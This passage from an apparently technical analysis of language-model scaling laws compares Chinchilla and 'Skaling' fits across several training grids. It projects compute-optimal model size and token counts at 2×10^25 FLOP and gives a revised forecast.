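The losses on the Farseer grid aren't comparable with the others. Li and colleagues report bits per character, and Meta's fits give losses about 1.8 times as high as Li's formula does for the same models, so the two papers seem to use different units. Ratios between losses from the same fit are still meaningful, and they are enough to calculate a saving in compute.

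### Projecting to 2 × 10^25 FLOP

For this budget, C/6 is 3.33 × 10^24. With the Skaling coefficients for the Farseer grid, G is (0.32 × 290 / (0.39 × 6,000))^(1/0.71), or about 0.0106, and the exponent for model size is 0.39/0.71, or 0.549. That gives N* = 313 billion parameters and D* = 10.6 trillion tokens, or 34 tokens per parameter.

The Chinchilla coefficients for the same runs give 86 billion parameters and 39 trillion tokens, or about 450 tokens per parameter. Videau's team reports about 380, which corresponds to 94 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens. Rounding explains the difference, since any α from 0.265 to 0.275 would appear as 0.27, and that range gives ratios from about 300 to 690.

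The team also estimated the best ratio of tokens to parameters without a scaling law, by finding where adding 1% more parameters lowers the loss as much as adding 1% more tokens. Both of its methods found that the best ratio falls as compute grows. Extrapolating these trends and the Skaling law gives 20 to 40 tokens per parameter at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 30 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 330 billion parameters and train on 10 trillion tokens.

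The largest run in the fit used 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP, so projecting to this budget extrapolates almost 5,000-fold, though Videau's team describes the budget as one order of magnitude beyond the data.

There are good reasons to doubt the figure of 34. Li and colleagues concluded from the same set of runs that the best ratio rises steadily with compute. Their formula can't be used to check this at this budget because, with its printed coefficients, the predicted loss keeps falling as the model grows, even beyond 10 trillion parameters. Meta's Skaling fit to the L-shaped part of the Farseer grid gives about 170 tokens per parameter, five times as many as the full fit, although it predicted the seven largest runs better.

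How parameters are counted may also matter. Li and colleagues leave out embedding parameters, and doing so can make the best ratio appear to fall with compute (section 3). Ajroldi and colleagues include them, and Meta's grid apparently does too. On both of those grids, the ratio in the Skaling fit rises with compute.

### Repeating the projection with other runs

On Meta's grid, the new law moves the recommended ratio at this budget in the opposite direction, from 30 tokens per parameter under the Chinchilla fit to 79 under the Skaling fit. Videau's team therefore treats the direction of the change as specific to each dataset and architecture.

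The table adds the OpenEuroLLM fits, the 2024 refit of DeepMind's runs, and *Distillation Scaling Laws*. That paper used the Skaling formula in 2025 but did not study k in detail. Its coefficients for ordinary training are A = 3,355, B = 18,186, α = 0.408, β = 0.431, k = 0.452 and E = 1.220.

| Runs | Law | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer grid | Chinchilla | 86 billion | 39 trillion | 450 | 0.56 |
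| Farseer grid | Skaling | 313 billion | 10.6 trillion | 34 | 0.44 |
| Meta's grid | Chinchilla | 333 billion | 10.0 trillion | 30 | 1.88 |
| Meta's grid | Skaling | 206 billion | 16.2 trillion | 79 | 1.56 |
| OpenEuroLLM | Chinchilla | 91 billion | 36 trillion | 400 | 1.79 |
| OpenEuroLLM | Skaling | 163 billion | 20.5 trillion | 125 | 1.52 |
| *Distillation Scaling Laws* | Skaling | 495 billion | 6.7 trillion | 14 | 1.59 |
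| DeepMind, 2024 refit | Chinchilla | 445 billion | 7.5 trillion | 17 | 1.90 |

The Skaling fits agree with one another somewhat better than the Chinchilla fits do. The Skaling ratios range from 14 to 125, while the Chinchilla ratios range from 17 to 450. But even their ninefold range is too wide to support a rule of thumb.

A developer also can't estimate k well from runs that all use the same ratio. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* shows, for a related formula, that adding an interaction between size and data makes the coefficients harder to separate when the ratio is fixed. The grids here avoid this problem because they cover a wide range of ratios.

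### How much compute the new split saves

The compute-equivalent gain from section 6 works for the Skaling law too, and k cancels out of it. Suppose the Skaling fit to the Farseer grid is right, but a developer keeps the old split of 94 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens. The sum in brackets is then 9.0% larger than at the best split. It falls as C^(−0.176) along the optimum, so the gain from switching is

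1.090^(1/0.176) = 1.6

The old split uses only 1.6 times as much compute as necessary, even though its ratio of tokens to parameters is 11 times too high. Its loss is 0.450, compared with 0.435 for the optimal split. With the 450 tokens per parameter from the rounded coefficients, the compute factor would be 1.7.

The gain is even smaller on the other two grids, at 1.17-fold on Meta's and 1.15-fold on OpenEuroLLM's. These calculations all assume the new law is right. If the Chinchilla fit is right instead, moving to the Skaling split would waste a factor of 1.5 on the Farseer grid and about 1.1 on the other two.

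### Why the predicted loss depends on E

The two laws' predictions differ much more for the loss itself. At 4 × 10^21 FLOP, near the top of the Farseer grid, the Chinchilla and Skaling fits predict almost the same best loss, 0.79 and 0.78. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, they predict 0.56 and 0.44. On Meta's grid, the gap grows from 0.04 nats at 10^21 FLOP to 0.31 nats at 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

This happens because a low k can partly substitute for a high E. Real losses fall more and more slowly as compute grows. The Chinchilla law can fit much of that slowdown only with a high floor, E, while the Skaling law can fit it with a low k, which makes the reducible loss shrink more slowly. On the Farseer grid, E makes up 80% of the predicted loss at 2 × 10^25 FLOP under the Chinchilla fit and 7% under the Skaling fit.

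None of the runs is large enough to reveal the floor, so Videau's team doesn't take its value of 0.03 as evidence that loss can fall almost to zero. Other formulas have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two laws to the same 117 runs on program code, with average errors of 1.03% and 0.82%. One law implies an irreducible loss of 0.22 and the other implies zero.

Videau's team also fitted the laws to differences in loss between pairs of runs, where E cancels out, and estimated E afterwards. On the seven largest Farseer runs, this cut the Chinchilla law's error from 2.46% to 0.79%, below the Skaling law's 1.55% with the same method. Part of the Chinchilla law's original error on the Farseer grid therefore came from a poor estimate of E rather than from the missing interaction. On Meta's three largest runs, the Skaling law still had a much lower error than the Chinchilla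 law, at 0.41% against 3.67%.

Even fits of a single formula can disagree this much. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for Chinchilla-type fits that matched four published sets of runs at least as well as the standard fitting method did. Extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the fits for each set differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of this range comes from poor optimisation, since the standard method missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best differed 75-fold.

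Adding k can't narrow this range for a given fitting error, because every Chinchilla fit is also a Skaling fit with k = 1. The projections here also reach much further than 300-fold. Ajroldi and colleagues say their own laws extrapolate well over about one order of magnitude, and that it is unclear whether they hold much beyond that.

The floor also affects how much future compute will help. Increasing compute tenfold from 2 × 10^25 FLOP lowers the loss on the Farseer grid by a further 0.029 under the Chinchilla fit and 0.062 under the Skaling fit. Czech and colleagues mention a point at which the irreducible loss dominates and the choice of split stops mattering. That point takes much more compute to reach under the Skaling fit.

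### The revised forecast

Before August 2026, a forecaster using the 2024 refit would have predicted that a compute-optimal run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would use 445 billion parameters and 7.5 trillion tokens. The parameter estimate had a standard error of a factor of 1.6, so the model would probably have had between 280 and 710 billion parameters.

It seems reasonable to put 70% of the weight on the new law and leave 30% on the Chinchilla law. The new law did best in nearly all the tests of loss, including one by an independent team. But those tests are weaker evidence about the best split, and the law's advantage on the largest Farseer runs disappeared with a different fitting method. If the forecaster doesn't know which set of runs most resembles the developer's, they can divide each law's weight equally among its four rows in the table of projections.

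Averaging the logarithms then gives about 240 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens. The disagreement among the fits alone gives a standard error of a factor of 1.9. Including the factor of 1.6 for each fit's own uncertainty raises it to 2.2, for a range of about 110 to 530 billion parameters and 6 to 31 trillion tokens. The old estimate was too confident, and the best model is probably somewhat smaller than that estimate implied. A developer could narrow this range a lot by fitting the law to its own runs. Including serving costs (section 5) would reduce the best model size further.

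The capability forecast changes much less. With the same 70% weight, the average gain from switching to the new split is about 1.3-fold on the Farseer grid and 1.1-fold on the other two. If compute grows fivefold a year, a given capability arrives about two months earlier with the Farseer grid and two to three weeks earlier with the others.

The lower predicted losses shouldn't add to this. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly twice this budget in 2024, so forecasters already know roughly what such models can do, whatever loss a formula assigns to them. For larger budgets, the Skaling law predicts that loss will keep falling faster than Chinchilla implies. But if a forecaster refits the link between loss and benchmark scores along with the law (section 7), much of the difference in predicted scores will probably disappear.
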